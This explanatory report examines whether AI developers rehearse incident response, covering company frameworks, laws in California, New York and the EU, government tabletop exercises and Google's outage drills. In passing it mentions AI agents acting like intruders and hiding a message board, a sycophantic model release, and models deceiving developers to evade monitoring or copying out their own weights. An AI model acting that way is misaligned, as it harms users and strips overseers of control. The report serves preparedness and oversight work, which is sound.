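When Anthropic announced that framework in December 2025, it said the document covers the protection of model weights and the response to safety incidents, and is meant to satisfy California's law and other regulations. According to the Future of Life Institute, the framework has staff identify possible AI events through several channels, decide whether one meets a legal definition of an incident, and notify an AI Incident Commander. A response team then assembles with experts on the subject, and the company reports to the authorities by the legal deadline.

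That is an advance on 2024, when Neilon found only a commitment to develop such procedures. A named role for the commander also matches part of the survey's item about plans. But if the team assembles only after someone has notified the commander, the response depends on calling people in, and a drill would measure how long that takes at three in the morning. The institute's summary gives no time limit for assembling the team and doesn't mention practice.

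The other two documents add less. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has chapters on industry recommendations, a safety roadmap, risk reports and governance, but none on incident response. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, one of its transparency pages, mentions an emergency alerting and response system that employees can use to report potentially harmful uses of its services. The system helps detect incidents, but a company could have one without rehearsing the rest of the response.

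Anthropic also publishes reports on misuse of its models, including one in November 2025 about a cyber-espionage campaign run largely by AI. The reports describe how the company detected and responded to the misuse. Like OpenAI's July account, they do not make clear whether the responders had practised.

If Anthropic wants to commit to drills, it would matter which document contains the promise. The Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary, and Anthropic can rewrite it, just as OpenAI dropped a drill clause from its own policy. Breaking a promise made in the compliance framework would carry legal risk.

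### Google DeepMind's and Meta's documents

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, uses some terms that sound like incident response but mean something else. An "alert threshold" is a warning level, based partly on test results, which flags that a model may be approaching a dangerous ability. When a model reaches that level, the company draws up a "response plan", which consists mainly of added safeguards. Staff would prepare this plan in working hours over days or weeks, so it has little to do with on-call work.

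Google DeepMind briefly discusses actual incidents in the chapter on risk management. It writes that it learns from detecting, mitigating, responding to and reporting them, and that the lessons improve its "tools, training, processes, policies, and response efforts". "Training" could mean staff training, but the company doesn't elaborate, and the chapter includes no schedule for practice.

The same chapter mentions penetration testing of Google's security infrastructure, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. A penetration test can also serve as a drill if the defenders don't know about it and someone times their reaction. Google DeepMind describes its testing only as a way to assess and improve security.

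Google DeepMind told the institute that it had fully implemented every policy, process and safeguard in version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework. That may well be true, but a company can fully implement a general statement about learning from incidents without holding a drill. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, describes the new governance section as thin and says the framework still depends on the company's own judgement, with little external accountability. Google has also long rehearsed outages, so its AI staff may practise under a programme that the framework would not need to cover.

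Meta's case is similarly puzzling, though the evidence about its engineering is better. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* focuses on catastrophic risks from chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Meta announced this version on 8 April 2026 in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta says in the framework that it would update a model's preparedness report if the model were involved in a major incident. The public could eventually learn something about a response from such an update, but only after a serious failure.

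Two months later, Meta published *Lights Out Systems On* (2026), which introduces tests of what happens when a data centre loses power instantly, without the hours of warning that a hurricane gives. Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues, who work on Meta's infrastructure, explain how they prepared, which trade-offs they accepted and how they checked that the systems were ready. They trace Meta's disaster recovery programme back to Hurricane Sandy in 2012.

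These tests show that Meta has the staff, habits and money to run large rehearsals, and that it is willing to publish an account of them. They are not evidence that Meta drills for a dangerous model. "Zero-notice" describes the power failure, and the people running the test may know to the minute when it will come. The tests also focus on whether systems survive, while the outcome of an AI incident may depend on whether a tired person recognises strange behaviour and has the authority to stop it.

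### How much silence proves

If a company's safety framework doesn't mention a practice, that is only weak evidence that the company doesn't follow it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria that they derived from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34 per cent. They scored only what the frameworks contain, so a company with strong but unpublished practices could score below one with weaker practices and clearer documents.

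Public commitments can also overstate what a company does. The paper cites xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. The paper's scores also reflect whether a commitment is present, not whether the process behind it works. A promise of yearly drills would therefore earn credit even if every drill was easy and held during working hours.

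Stelling and colleagues still think that a low score means a framework probably describes inadequate risk management, because their criteria cover things that companies ought to document in public. That inference is fair for some commitments, such as a promise to pause development at a certain level of danger, which puts little pressure on a company if nobody outside has heard of it. The inference is weaker for drills, because they train people equally well whether or not the public knows about them.

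The survey and the passages on incident response disclose no drills at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta, but that doesn't mean these companies hold none. All three run services that need people on call, so it would be surprising if nobody there had ever practised. None of these sources, including Z.ai's answer, shows whether anyone has practised the narrower task of stopping a misbehaving model at night with only the on-shift crew.

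### The case for publishing drill records

The main argument for publishing information about drills is that outsiders could tell whether a drill programme is still running. Outsiders could see that OpenAI had deleted its drill clause, for example, but not whether the drills had ever started. Anthropic made a similar argument when it welcomed California's law, saying that once transparency is a legal duty, companies cannot quietly abandon their commitments as models grow more capable or competition intensifies.

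Other developers could also learn from drill records. If one company finds in a drill that its night analyst lacks permission to cut off an agent's tools, others should probably check their own permissions soon. A channel for sharing such findings partly exists. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A flaw exposed by a drill might count as a vulnerability, but slow decisions and unanswered phones don't obviously fit any of these categories. The Forum reported in February 2026 that members had successfully shared information. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Forum didn't say which companies had done so or what types of incident they had shared information about.

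If one company published details of its drills, it would also be harder for the others to call publication impractical. Stelling and colleagues make this point about safety commitments in general, and Meta's article on power loss makes it more plausible for drills.

### The case against

The most obvious objection to publishing a full after-action report is that an attacker would learn from it which alerts staff miss, who can shut down a model and how long that takes on a Sunday. A company can reduce this danger by waiting to publish until it has fixed the faults, but some weaknesses, such as a small night crew, may last for years.

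Lawyers also have reasons to resist disclosure. A written record that responders failed a drill in March could become evidence against the company after a real failure in June. Promising drills is also risky. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, and that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promises four drills a year and holds three may be worse off legally than one that holds two without promising any. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments can create liability, but they regard this as the accountability frameworks are supposed to provide.

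A more serious objection, at least for safety, is that publication could make drills less useful for finding faults. If executives know that journalists will compare the results, they may choose easier scenarios, warn the team in advance or avoid testing the night shift. The company with the hardest drills would then look the worst prepared. Responders may also be less candid about their mistakes if they expect strangers to read about them.

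These objections apply mostly to publishing scenarios and detailed results. They are much weaker against publishing the conditions of the drills: how many the company held, how many were unannounced, how many took place outside working hours, whether they used live systems, and what share of corrections were completed by the deadline. This information would be of little use to an attacker, and executives would gain nothing by making the scenarios easier. They could still inflate the count with trivial drills, so someone independent would have to check the full records.

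Anthropic already has a comparable arrangement for its risk reports. Its Responsible Scaling Policy covers what the company may redact before publication, how it selects outside reviewers and what access they get. The same reviewers could read the after-action reports and state publicly whether the drills were demanding and whether the company had fixed the problems the drills exposed.

If a government required this, it would also have to decide which companies to cover, since a start-up with 12 employees can't staff a night rota, let alone run a drill every quarter. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a policy proposal from June, sets one possible threshold: developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Companies of that size can afford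 a round-the-clock response team and an outside observer for its drills.

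## What governments require of AI developers and practise with them

California, New York and the European Union have each adopted rules that set deadlines for AI developers to report serious incidents, but none of these rules requires them to hold drills. A company whose staff have never practised may miss the shorter deadlines, though any company that reports on time has complied, whether or not it practised. Some general security standards do require practice, mainly for responding to break-ins. Governments have also run a few exercises of their own, some with AI developers and some without.

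### California and New York

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. All of them must report critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must also publish a framework describing their approach to ten subjects, including "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents". The act leaves the content to the company. It does not require companies to train responders, staff an on-call rotation or rehearse the plan, so a few paragraphs about a plan would probably be enough to comply.

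California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring counts if the way it does so shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 apparently injured nobody, so it would probably qualify only if OpenAI's agents had deceived OpenAI in that way. Responders therefore need to practise for many events that they would not have to report to California.

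New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to the legal summary *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the original text with text much closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

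New York's deadline is 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. In California, the period starts when the developer discovers the incident. A company whose staff let a test continue after an alert, as OpenAI's did on 27 June 2026, might argue that it had not yet discovered an incident. In New York, the period also starts once the developer learns enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, which makes that argument harder. A company that learns such facts at six on a Friday evening has until six on Monday evening, so it needs a lawyer who can be reached at the weekend.

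New York also requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they handle incidents, and to give the state a first, second and third contact person. These contacts can help officials reach the company, but the act doesn't require any of them to answer at night.

Neither state requires a company to keep records from an incident or a drill. If a company redacts a document it is legally required to publish, it must keep the unredacted version for five years. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* contains the same rule. This rule would not normally cover a responder's log or an after-action report.

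Drills can become compulsory indirectly in these states, because a large developer must comply with its own framework, including any promise of drills in it. The maximum fine for breaking the framework is $1 million in California. In New York it is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI had no such duty when it dropped its drill clause in 2025.

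Both laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A covered company that falsely claimed to have held emergency drills could therefore be breaking the law even if it had never promised to hold any.

### The European code

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to comply. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI developers, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the companies that have signed the code's safety and security chapter. Meta declined, so it must show by other means that it complies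 with the act. The Commission was due to begin enforcement in August 2026.

The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. In a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting said they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would be covered. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

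| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
| Later reports | Optional | Optional | At least every four weeks until the incident is resolved; final report within 60 days of that |
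| Records to keep | Unredacted versions of published documents, 5 years | Unredacted versions of published documents, 5 years | Incident records, 5 years; model documentation, 10 years |
| Response readiness | Describe the approach in a published framework | Describe it in detail in a published framework | Provide adequate resources; have a security team that handles breaches |
| Duty to drill | None | None | None |

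The Code covers more kinds of incident than the American laws. A serious cybersecurity breach counts even if nobody is hurt, and the Code's examples include cyberattacks, stolen weights and a model that copies its own weights out of storage. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably qualify, and OpenAI's report would be due five days after it learned that its models were involved.

Signatories must also describe the chain of events, the harm and the company's response in their first report, and add a root cause analysis in the final one. The drafters warned that relevant information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company becomes aware of an incident. This is a practical reason to rehearse taking notes and saving logs along with containment, since a tired team focused on stopping an agent may destroy evidence for the report.

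The closest the Code comes to requiring drills is in an appendix on security. Signatories commit to having a security team that handles breaches "in a timely and effective manner", to frequent red-teaming as appropriate, and to training staff to recognise and report insider threats, which include models trying to escape. A regulator could argue that a company cannot know whether its response is timely and effective until it has tried it, especially as signatories are meant to interpret the Code's terms in light of their purpose. A company could reply that the same appendix lists outside reviews, red-teaming and rewards for finding bugs, and that the drafters could have added drills if they had wanted them.

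The first draft of the Code had a measure called "Serious Incident Response Readiness". The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) moved it to another part of the text because some respondents thought it belonged elsewhere. The final version has no measure of that name.

The research organisation METR wrote two templates to show developers what a framework under the Code might look like, and the differences between them give some idea of what changed late in the drafting. The April 2025 template, which followed the third draft, left a space for corrective measures under "Serious incident response readiness". METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), updated that August to match the final Code, keeps the heading, but the text below it covers only identifying, documenting and reporting incidents. METR also removed references to NIST's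 Special Publication 800-53, ISO 27001 and SOC 2, and listed this among the changes that reflected the final Code. All three are cybersecurity standards that deal with preparation for incidents.

### Security standards that ask for practice

NIST's Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls, which are safeguards that an organisation can adopt or a customer can demand. Control IR-2 requires the organisation to train people according to their role in incident response, first when they take on the role and then at regular intervals. Control IR-3 requires the organisation to test whether its response works. NIST leaves the intervals blank for whoever applies the catalogue to fill in.

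FedRAMP, the programme that US federal agencies use to approve cloud services, sets incident response training and testing requirements for companies that want to sell to those agencies. Its baselines for the fifth revision of NIST's control catalogue, SP 800-53, require responders to repeat their training at least once a year. A service approved at the moderate level needs a functional test of its incident response every year. At the high level, the company must test every six months, with a functional test at least once a year, and its training must include simulated events. Neither the training nor the testing requirement calls for tests that are unannounced or held at night.

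ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. Auditors look for a plan, assigned roles, evidence that the people in those roles are competent, and signs that the company learns from its incidents. The standard sets no interval for drills, so a company largely chooses its own and then has to show that it followed its own rules.

A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's opinion on a company's controls. The auditor checks for evidence that the company responds to incidents under a defined programme. The guidance accompanying the criteria includes periodic tests of the recovery plan, with scenarios in which key people are unavailable. An AI developer could face a similar problem if an incident began at a weekend. However, the guidance only illustrates how a company might meet the criteria, and an auditor can accept other evidence.

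All three apply to particular services or systems, and a company may leave its research computers out of scope. OpenAI's incidents in July and September 2026 began in tests and training, but a yearly exercise on a company's commercial product might never involve the people who run test and training systems. If federal agencies reach a model through another company's cloud, the cloud provider may also do much of the required testing.

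A cyber exercise would still be useful practice for a model-behaviour incident, because responders would go through most of the same steps. If the scenario were a stolen password, they might also practise cutting off an account. These steps would have helped in July 2026, when the agents behaved much like human intruders.

But such an exercise would have done little to prepare OpenAI for the flattering version of GPT-4o, an incident with no attacker, stolen account or outage. Somebody had to judge from the model's answers that it was harmful, decide how bad it was, and find out whether an older version was any better. A security team that rehearses data theft every six months would get no practice at this. NIST's controls allow a company to choose a misbehaving model as its scenario, so it could meet the requirement and rehearse the harder case in the same exercise. But they also allow it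 to repeat the stolen-password scenario every year.

### Exercises with governments

In June 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran what officials called the first joint simulation of a cyberattack on a critical AI system. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* describes a four-hour tabletop exercise at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. More than 50 AI experts took part, from the US government, international government offices and companies including OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Palantir.

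CISA did not disclose the scenario. Clayton Romans, an official at the agency, said it dealt with current threats and how government and industry could share information about them. The main result he reported was that CISA learned whom to contact at the companies if an AI incident happened, and the companies learned whom to contact in government. A participant from the security company Palo Alto Networks said the discussion also identified possible future threats.

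Knowing whom to call is valuable, but an equal share of the four hours would have given each of the 50 participants less than five minutes to speak, even if the organisers had used none of the time themselves. The exercise also couldn't show whether the contacts would answer the phone outside office hours, which CISA could test at almost no cost by calling them on a Saturday night.

CISA held a second tabletop exercise in September 2024 at the San Francisco headquarters of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. The scenario was an incident involving an AI system in the financial sector. The agency used both exercises to write its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published in January 2025. The playbook is a guide to voluntary information sharing that sets out what a company should tell CISA about an attack or a vulnerability, how the agency may use and pass on the information,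 and which legal protections apply. Following the playbook might save a company time during an incident, but it doesn't involve rehearsing the company's own response.

The research organisation RAND has run exercises for government officials that deal more directly with dangerous models. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports on three sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet.

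The scenario had two rounds. In the first, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had funded and publicly backed the model's developer. The officials could put pressure on the developer, but doing so meant admitting that the government had backed a company whose model was being used for crime. In the second round, a competitor published the weights of an equally capable model with few safeguards, and the officials lost that leverage.

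Participants spent time debating whether they were facing a national crisis, because nobody had agreed beforehand what would count as one. They also relied on the developer's account of how dangerous its model was, because the government had no independent way to check. Negotiations with other countries were too slow to help. The officials concluded that governments should agree on thresholds in advance, build their own capacity to test models, and set up a structured way for developers to share information with them.

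If governments have to rely on what a developer tells them, the quality of their response depends on the developer's responders. In July 2026, the people leading OpenAI's response did not know that colleagues had already seen the agents' message board, so they could not have told a minister about it. Governments that run a cabinet exercise without a developer are assuming that somebody at the company has already worked out what is happening.

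RAND's American exercises had a similar focus. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) summarises four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, in which a simulated committee of the National Security Council had to recommend a US government response. Repeating a scenario with different groups helps show whether a difficulty comes from the problem or from the participants. Developers could do the same by giving every crew on the rotation the same drill.

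### Proposals for regular drills

The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) makes the clearest recommendation that developers should practise. Loss of control means situations in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI system. The report advises developers to write clear escalation protocols and to "conduct regular training exercises to ensure their effectiveness".

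They are concerned about escalation because the industry's published safety frameworks disagree on how to escalate a risk, and no clear threshold exists for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Delays matter because containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger. They think ordinary cybersecurity tools such as firewalls remain essential but may not be enough. In June 2026, eleven months after the report, OpenAI decided to let its test continue. Practice in escalation is meant to improve decisions of this kind.

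Somani and colleagues advise developers on exercises but do not propose requiring them by law. They suggest that governments consider mandatory reporting of AI risks and incidents. Lawmakers in California and New York have since required reporting but left exercises to the companies.

Academic proposals focus more on planning and detection. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), which discusses China's AI regulations among others, proposes that developers announce in advance how they will test models for dangerous capabilities, which results would trigger a heightened response, and what security measures would follow. They would then run the tests at set intervals. Developers would therefore make some decisions before an emergency, while they still have time to think. But, like red-teaming, the tests would not show whether a night crew can apply the security measures.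 Some researchers also want governments to test their own emergency response with regular drills.

RAND's European sessions suggest that practice can be useful before anyone has written an escalation rule, because the officials learned how badly they needed a threshold by trying to manage without one. One objection to compulsory drills is that they are premature, since responders cannot rehearse a rule that does not exist, and Somani and colleagues themselves found no consensus on which warning signs matter. A developer could address this by starting with a tabletop exercise, which could show it the same need for a threshold, and saving the more disruptive live drills until it has a rule to test.

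A better objection to requiring drills by law is that companies would treat them as a formality. Under FedRAMP, for example, a company can meet the yearly requirement with an easy scenario on a weekday afternoon. A regulator could prevent some of this by requiring some drills to take place outside working hours, or by sending an observer. US nuclear regulators already inspect emergency exercises at power plants. An AI regulator would need staff who can recognise when a scenario is too easy, and the experts who led the drafting of the European code have said that the EU's AI Office needs many more technical specialists.

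Lawmakers could ease concerns about confidentiality by exempting drill records from public records laws, as California and New York already do for critical safety incident reports. Officials could then read about a company's weaknesses without revealing them to attackers.

New York may be able to take a first step without a new law. The office that administers the RAISE Act can consider further reporting or publication requirements if they would improve safety and transparency, and the act mentions plans and protocols as possible subjects. The office could perhaps ask large developers for the date, start time and type of their latest drill. Its legal case for ordering them to hold one would be weaker, because its rules have to implement the act, which doesn't mention drills.

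## Google's outage drills and on-call training

Google began deliberately breaking its own systems in 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. Among companies that build frontier AI models, it has published the fullest account of how it trains people to respond to failures. Most of that account concerns outages in services such as Search and Gmail, so an AI developer must work out how much applies to a model that misbehaves.

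The training is for site reliability engineers (SREs), who keep a service running and usually take turns on call for it. Google described their methods in two books, *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) and *The Site Reliability Workbook* (2018). Beyer, Jones and colleagues (2026) have since rewritten the first as *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition*. The rules and figures below come from the older books, and some may have changed. Those books also describe specialist teams, whereas the developers of many Google services answer alerts themselves.

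### How a new responder qualifies

Most SRE teams expect a new hire to need three to nine months to get ready for on-call duty, according to *On-Call*, a chapter of Google's *The Site Reliability Workbook*. *Accelerating SREs to On-Call and Beyond*, a chapter of Google's earlier book *Site Reliability Engineering*, covers the steps in that preparation.

New hires first read postmortems, the software industry's after-action reports, and then work through a checklist covering each part of the system. The Search team's version names the experts on that part, lists what a trainee must know, such as how to roll back a release, and ends with questions. A mentor checks the answers. Trainees can only view the live system at first, and they earn permission to change it as they complete sections. The analyst in the invented 02:40 drill discovered a missing permission during an incident. A team that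 ties permissions to training has a reason to notice such a gap before the trainee goes on call.

Trainees also practice repairing real software before they answer alerts. The team takes one copy of a service out of live use and feeds it artificial traffic. An experienced engineer then breaks it, perhaps with a wrong setting or a memory leak, and the trainee has to find the fault.

The trainee next shadows an on-call colleague. The alerting system copies alerts to the trainee, at first only in business hours, while the colleague responds. The trainee can follow the incident without time pressure, and the two go over the colleague's reasoning afterwards. Some teams then add reverse shadowing, in which the trainee takes every alert and the experienced engineer diagnoses the same problem independently, without changing anything, and helps if necessary. Comparing the two diagnoses makes it easier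 to tell whether a trainee who fixed the problem understood it or got lucky.

Some teams at Google end on-call training with a kind of exam, while others accept a completed checklist. Google does not describe a company-wide certification.

An AI developer that has to set up a response team quickly could learn from a Google team in Mountain View, California, which had three months to take over three services. Four of its seven members were new to the company. The other three shadowed the outgoing team after two months and took over after three, with the outgoing team as backup. The four new hires began shadowing their three colleagues only after that handover.

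### The Wheel of Misfortune

Engineers keep practising after they qualify, through a role-play called the Wheel of Misfortune. A game master prepares a scenario, often a past outage that newer colleagues weren't there for and older ones have forgotten. One engineer responds in front of the team, or two respond as primary and backup.

The game master announces an alert. The responder says what they would check, and the game master describes what the graph or log would show. If the responder calls another team, the game master plays that team. A session lasts 30 to 60 minutes, and the most committed teams hold one every week. In a team of eight, a weekly session with one responder would make each person the responder six or seven times a year.

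The Wheel of Misfortune has the usual limits of a tabletop exercise. In *Disaster Planning*, a chapter of Google's book on security, Robinson, Noonan and colleagues suggest a partial remedy. If the plan requires a responder to alert the forensics team, the responder should actually do so during the exercise. They also want choices to have consequences, so that a group that takes an email server offline, for example, can't send email for the rest of the session.

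Every quarter, the Search team holds a more destructive exercise called "Let's burn a search cluster to the ground!" The engineers discuss and write down how they expect a group of servers to behave as they damage it. Then they damage it step by step and compare the results with their predictions. The exercise regularly turns up new bugs and shows the engineers where their understanding of the system is out of date.

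### How a company-wide test works

Google's largest drill is Disaster Recovery Testing, or DiRT, an annual event that lasts several days and involves hundreds of staff. Krishnan described it in *Weathering the Unexpected* (2012) after running the programme for six years.

Individual teams write tests of their own services. A central technical team reviews these tests and designs larger ones with experts from across the company who know which systems depend on each other. Coordinators schedule the tests so that they don't conflict, and a storyteller invents the disaster scenario. Business Insider reported that the DiRT team had ten engineers and ran its tests without warning.

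During a drill, Google bars key staff, experts and leaders from taking part in the response. The drill's fictional scenario can explain their absence. In the 2007 scenario, zombies invaded a data centre. Krishnan explained in *Google Vs. Zombies* (Claburn, 2013) that zombies go after people, which made the test more about staff than machines.

Barring experts from a weekday drill is a good way to simulate weekend staffing. The team learns what it can do without its most knowledgeable engineer, without waking anyone. But the remaining responders are already awake and probably at their desks, so the test can't replace an off-hours drill. They may also know that the yearly event is under way, even when Google doesn't announce the individual test.

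Several safeguards limit the damage:

- Experts from several departments review every test, and each test needs a plan for undoing it.
- Engineers can try a new test in a sandbox first.
- A service that would certainly fail is exempt, and Google counts it as having failed already.
- A command centre watches all the tests, and its staff can reverse one or repair the damage.

These precautions don't always work. Krishnan acknowledges that DiRT has caused accidental outages and sometimes lost the company money. Google's *Emergency Response* describes a disaster test in which engineers blocked access to one database out of a hundred. Within minutes, people inside and outside the company lost access to important systems. The engineers stopped the test and tried to undo the change, but the undo procedure failed because nobody had tried it in a test environment. They restored access within an hour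 by another method that they had already tested. They also didn't follow the company's incident response process, which was only a few weeks old and which many staff had not yet learned. Google now requires engineers to test the undo procedure before any test of that size.

After a test, somebody has to fix the faults it exposed. In a sidebar to Krishnan's article, Tom Limoncelli, another Google engineer, gives a fictionalised example in which an engineer restoring a database finds that one command in the instructions is out of date and that the disk is too small. The person running the test reports each fault in the company's ordinary bug database, with a label for that year's DiRT, and people track everything with that label over the next few months. Using the ordinary database is sensible because the corrections appear alongside the engineers' other work instead of in a separate report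 that they might overlook.

### What the tests found

The best-documented DiRT test simulated an earthquake near Google's headquarters in Mountain View. Engineers shut down a data centre and then disconnected the headquarters campus. After the data centre shut down, some teams moved their services to their own workstations, which stopped working when the campus went offline. Login systems also failed, locking most teams out of their computers.

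Offices elsewhere were supposed to take over the on-call work, but the setting that would redirect alerts to them depended on a system that the "earthquake" had knocked out. The system for approving business decisions moved successfully to a new location, but all the approvers were in Mountain View, and only they could change the list of approvers.

The emergency communications plan did even worse. In the first exercise, only one person found the plan and joined the right conference call. In the next drill, more than 100 people found it, and Google learned that the line could hold only 40.

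That jump is some of the clearest published evidence that Google's drills improve its response. The task was simple, however, and Google doesn't report a comparable before-and-after result for diagnosing a difficult fault. Robinson and colleagues list questions that Google asked in a broader earthquake test in 2019, such as who would come to work if employees had to look after their families, but they don't publish the answers.

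It is unclear from these accounts whether Google holds DiRT tests at night. *Emergency Response* asks readers whether they would prefer a failure at 2 a.m. on a Saturday or while their best people are monitoring a test they have carefully reviewed. This is a good argument for testing machines during the day, since the aim is to find faults as safely as possible, but daytime tests don't show how well people respond at night, when responding is harder.

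The simulated attacks that Google's Red Team runs on the company are closer to unannounced drills. Robinson and colleagues say the team typically warns senior leaders but not the responders. They don't say at what hours the attacks take place.

### The on-call rules

Google also treats the on-call rotation as part of training, because responders learn from real incidents as long as they don't handle too many. Google's *Being On-Call* gives the main rules for the rotation.

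| Subject | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Team size | At least 8 people at one site, or 6 at each of two sites | Keeps two people on call without exceeding the time limit |
| Time on call | No more than 25 per cent | Protects time for engineering projects |
| Incidents | No more than 2 per 12-hour shift | Each takes about 6 hours, including the follow-up |
| Response time | Typically 5 minutes for urgent services and 30 for others | A service that promises 99.99 per cent availability can be down for only about 13 minutes a quarter |
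| Minimum practice | On call at least once or twice a quarter | Engineers lose touch with a system they rarely handle |

Google prefers to split on-call teams between two sites in different time zones, so that each can cover the other's night. An AI developer with all its responders in San Francisco could adopt Google's on-call rules, but it would have no second site to cover its nights.

The last row addresses a problem Google calls "operational underload". Engineers who spend too long away from live systems may become overconfident or lose confidence, and they discover gaps in their knowledge only when an incident occurs. Besides regular on-call duty, Google recommends the Wheel of Misfortune and DiRT as remedies. It gives no measurements of how quickly the skill fades, so the rule appears to be based on experience.

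The rule also assumes that things break fairly often. According to Great Circle's *How often should your engineers be on call* (2018), a Google SRE typically receives a single-digit number of alerts a week, or slightly more. Someone on call for dangerous model behaviour might serve every month for a year without a serious case, and so meet Google's minimum without any practice at the task that matters most.

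### Amazon and Netflix

Other companies also cause failures deliberately. A 2012 post on the blog jmason.ie said, half-jokingly, that DiRT was clearly based on Amazon's GameDay, a planned event in which engineers bring down important systems and teams have to recover them. Netflix made failures routine with Chaos Monkey, a program that randomly shuts down servers in the live service, normally during working hours, when engineers are available.

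GameDay and DiRT train people to cope with a large failure. Chaos Monkey mostly pushes engineers to build software that keeps working when a server fails. If they succeed, nobody has to respond. An AI developer needs both, as the failure of OpenAI's automatic shutdown in September 2026 showed.

### Rehearsing a model that misbehaves

Google's methods suit faults that engineers can cause and then usually undo, such as a blocked database. An AI developer can't take back dangerous advice that its model has given to a real user, or recall stolen weights, so drills for these incidents must not expose real users or secrets to the fault.

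Google's *Incident Response* describes one of the company's own incidents that comes close to a model fault. It involved a 2017 update to the software behind Google Home, a smart speaker. On Monday 22 May, a developer noticed that devices were fetching a file far too often and paused the update. The team blamed the wrong bug, raised a limit on the servers and resumed the update. It reached every device on Saturday 3 June, and half of users' requests failed that weekend. Many users complained, but the support team didn't give the problem top priority until Sunday, and nobody declared an incident.

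Staff had an early warning and the problem grew over a weekend, as also happened with OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o. Google concluded that the team should have released the update on working days or paid for weekend cover, and should have waited until it knew the cause. An AI developer can adopt those rules without running drills.

Detection is harder to copy from Google's drills. The speakers at least produced error messages, which a monitor can count. The new edition of Google's book has a chapter on major outages in which no component fails, and a model that flatters users would count as one. A drill for this kind of failure has to test whether people recognise bad answers from a system that appears healthy.

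The Wheel of Misfortune needs the least adaptation. Because a model may not repeat a fault on request, the game master could give the responder saved answers from a real incident, some normal and some harmful. The responder would have to decide whether there is a pattern, how serious it is and whether to restore an older version of the model.

Developers could also adapt the Search team's quarterly exercise. On a copy of the model with no real users, engineers could add a hidden instruction to flatter people and strengthen it step by step. They would predict when the monitors would raise an alert, then see whether the monitors or the staff detected the problem first. Deleting the instruction would fix the fault and end the drill, but a fault that arose in training would be much harder to diagnose. To rehearse for that, a developer could deliberately train a faulty version of the model, which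 would cost more and need careful isolation.

A DiRT test of emergency access offers a model for drills in stopping an AI agent. Google's engineers practised getting into its networks while the normal permission system was down. The team that looks for intruders checked that the right alert appeared and that the request was legitimate. An AI developer could have its on-call analyst use an emergency permission to halt a harmless agent, testing both the control and the alarm that its use should trigger. To practise for the theft of model weights, a red team could try to copy a worthless decoy file.

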